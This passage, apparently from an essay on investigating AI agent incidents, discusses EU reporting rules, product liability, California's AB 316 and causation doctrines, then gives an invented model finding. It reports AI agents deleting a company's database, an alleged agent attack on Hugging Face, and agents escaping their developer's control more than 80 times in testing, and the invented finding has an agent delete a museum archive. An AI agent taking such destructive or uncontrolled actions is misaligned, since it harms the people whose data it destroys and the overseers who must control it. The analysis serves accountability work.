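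METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the web forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

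European law now provides something closer to that. The EU's July 2026 amendment to its AI Act lets the AI Office inspect premises, demand explanations, order a company to keep its records and appoint independent experts. These powers apply only to AI systems that the office supervises directly. They are meant for checking compliance with the Act, and that may not require a full account of what caused a loss.

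### When a company has to report

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

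Two days may not be enough to find out whether a disruption is irreversible. Crane believed for about two days that the PocketOS database was permanently lost. The Act allows for this by accepting an incomplete first report. Until the provider has told the authorities, it also may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes.

In draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents, the European Commission has proposed a broad reading of the causal link between an AI system and harm. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, an indirect link is enough, as when an AI system's wrong medical analysis causes harm only after a clinician acts on it. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, lists the permanence of the damage among the draft's factors for assessing harm to property.

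It is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. The 2026 amendment left the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026 and did not postpone Article 73 by name. But it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives these later dates for the reporting duty itself. That is probably the right reading, because no system is classed as high-risk under the Act until then. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. An ordinary coding agent may never be covered, since tidying a company's database is not by itself one of the listed high-risk uses.

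### What a claimant has to prove

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) revises the rules on compensation for defective products, which now include software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, according to the European Parliament's summary, but they can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

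Courts will also presume some of these points unless the manufacturer disproves them. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes the main presumptions:

- If the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

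A company that withholds its logs therefore risks a presumption that its agent was defective, but the claimant still has to connect the defect to the loss. The presumption about typical damage makes that easier by letting the claimant use general evidence in place of evidence about the particular case. If a fault in a harness usually leads to deleted files, the manufacturer has to show that the fault didn't delete them this time. The law firm CMS pointed out in *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) that how much this helps claimants will depend on national laws and judges. The directive would not have helped Crane, because it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes.

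California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to other people's fault. If a company is sued over a database its agent allegedly deleted, it can't escape liability by showing that nobody told the agent to do it, but it could still show that a scheduled job had deleted the database first.

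In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint treats that choice, which people at OpenAI made before any agent acted, as the cause that matters.

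The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". OpenAI's choices may still have caused this attack, even if every lab has the problem. Showing that the attack was foreseeable isn't enough to establish that a better test environment would have stopped it. That requires evidence about the safeguards, which METR's agreement excluded.

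The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of refusing to give details. Those details could show whether the same weaknesses recurred, especially if compared with the number of tests in which nothing went wrong.

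### More likely than not

In most civil cases in the United States and England, a claimant must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. When the only evidence is a difference in rates, some courts have asked whether the exposure at least doubled the risk. These courts rely on the attributable fraction, which exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2.

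In 1995, a US appeals court applied this test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. The court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

Epidemiologists, notably Sander Greenland and James Robins, have objected that the fraction can understate the probability of causation. If agents prevent some losses as well as causing others, the fraction is only a minimum. With a relative risk of 1.5, the fraction is 33% and a claim would fail the test, although the agents might have caused most of the losses that occurred when they were used. A relative risk below 2 therefore can't show that the agent probably wasn't the cause.

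Similar defendants also face very different liability under the test. If no other evidence is available, a company whose agents multiply the risk by 1.9 pays for none of the losses, even though the agents caused at least 47% of them. If the multiple is 2.1, the company pays for all of the losses, even though the agents may have caused only 52% of them.

### When several parties contributed

Courts have relaxed the but-for test in some cases where several parties acted wrongly and nobody could separate their effects. The software examples in the table are invented.

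| Rule | Leading case | Similar loss involving software |
|---|---|---|
| Material contribution: a party is liable if its share of the cause was more than trivial | *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (UK, 1956): a worker fell ill from dust, only some of which was his employer's fault | Two companies' agents gradually fill a disk until it fails |
| Material increase in risk: each party that added to the risk is liable | *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (UK, 2002): several employers had exposed workers to asbestos | Several contractors weaken a system's protections, and nobody can tell which weakness led to the loss |
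| Alternative liability: each party has to prove that it was not the cause | *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948): two hunters fired carelessly and one shot hit a third man's eye | Two agents send careless deletion requests with the same token, and the log doesn't show which one worked |
| Market share: each supplier pays in proportion to its sales | *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (California, 1980): many companies had made the same harmful drug | Many suppliers sold an identical faulty component, and nobody recorded whose was installed |

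English courts have confined the *Fairchild* rule to a narrow group of cases, mostly about asbestos. Market-share liability also suits AI agents poorly. The makers of the drug in *Sindell* sold essentially the same product, so each maker's sales were a fair estimate of its share of the harm. Agents from different companies have different failure rates, so a careful developer with many customers would pay for harm caused by a careless developer with few.

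These rules, like an agreement to divide a bill by Shapley values, concern who should pay when the evidence can't settle what caused the harm. If the evidence can't separate two causes, an investigator should report that and leave the choice of rule to the court.

### A model finding

Everything in the following finding is invented.

1. **Loss.** On 3 March, a museum lost 1,840 recorded interviews. It had already discarded the original tapes, and a recovery firm could not restore the files. The baseline is the archive as it stood that morning.
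2. **Timeline.** The nightly backup began failing on 14 January and alerted nobody. At 10:02 on 3 March, an archivist asked an AI agent to "clear out old copies". The catalogue program read the interview folder at 10:31. The agent requested the folder's deletion at 10:34, and a read at 10:36 failed because the folder did not exist. The clocks agreed to within five seconds.
3. **Direct cause.** The agent deleted the folder. Its request matches an entry in the storage server's log. The main rival explanation was a scheduled archiving job, which would have left a request from its own account. The server's log is complete for that morning and contains no such request.
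4. **Tests.** The team restored the run to 10:02, using dummy files with the original names and sizes, and reproduced all 31 recorded tool results. It then ran the replays in the table below.
5. **Missing evidence.** The harness did not keep the model's reasoning, so the team can't say why the agent chose this folder. Nobody can establish how the archivist would have answered a request for approval.
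6. **Confidence.** The team is almost certain that the agent deleted the folder and that the failed backup made the loss permanent. It is fairly confident that a clearer instruction would have prevented most such deletions. It has little confidence in the comparison with a technician.
7. **What would change the finding.** An earlier deletion request from another account would overturn paragraph 3. A larger trial with technicians could change the estimate of what difference using an agent made.

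| Change to the case | Evidence | Permanent losses per 100 | Reduction (approximate 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 replays | 62 | – |
| A technician does the job | Five technicians working on a copy, one of whom deleted the folder | 20 | 42 (−2 to 61) |
| The instruction mentions only exact duplicates | 100 replays | 9 | 53 (41 to 63) |
| The harness asks the archivist for approval | None | Unknown | Anywhere from 0 to 62 |
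| The backup works | 49 of 50 test restores succeeded | 1 | 61 (50 to 70) |

The reductions overlap, so they don't add up to 62. The table also separates the claim that the agent deleted the folder, which is certain, from the claim that a technician would have been safer, for which the evidence is weak. The relative risk is 62/20, or 3.1, which comfortably passes the doubling test. But it depends on what five people did, and the range for the reduction includes zero. A reader who saw only the 3.1 would trust it far too much.

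### The cost of being wrong

If the museum wrongly blames only the agent, it may ban the agent and leave the backup broken. The next time an employee deletes the wrong folder, that loss will also be permanent. If the museum wrongly clears the agent because the backup is a simpler explanation, the agent may later delete something the backup doesn't cover. Repairing the backup is worthwhile whichever explanation is right.

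Other precautions depend on how likely the agent is to be at fault, but that probability doesn't have to be above 50%. Suppose the museum thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is unusually dangerous. If it is, it has a 10% chance of destroying another collection, worth $100,000, in the next year. Assume for simplicity that requiring approval for deletions would prevent that loss, and that it would cost $2,000 in staff time. The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $3,000, so the museum should require approval even though it thinks the agent is probably no more dangerous than a person.

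The museum should not then rewrite the finding to say that the agent was probably dangerous, just to justify the precaution. A later investigator might count that statement as evidence, and a court might use it against the archivist or the developer. A false accusation can itself be hard to undo if somebody loses their job or the developer retires the model before anyone can test it again.

Precautions can also make evidence inaccessible, as OpenAI's deactivation of the main model did for METR. The museum can immediately revoke the agent's permission to delete files and still preserve everything needed for a replay.
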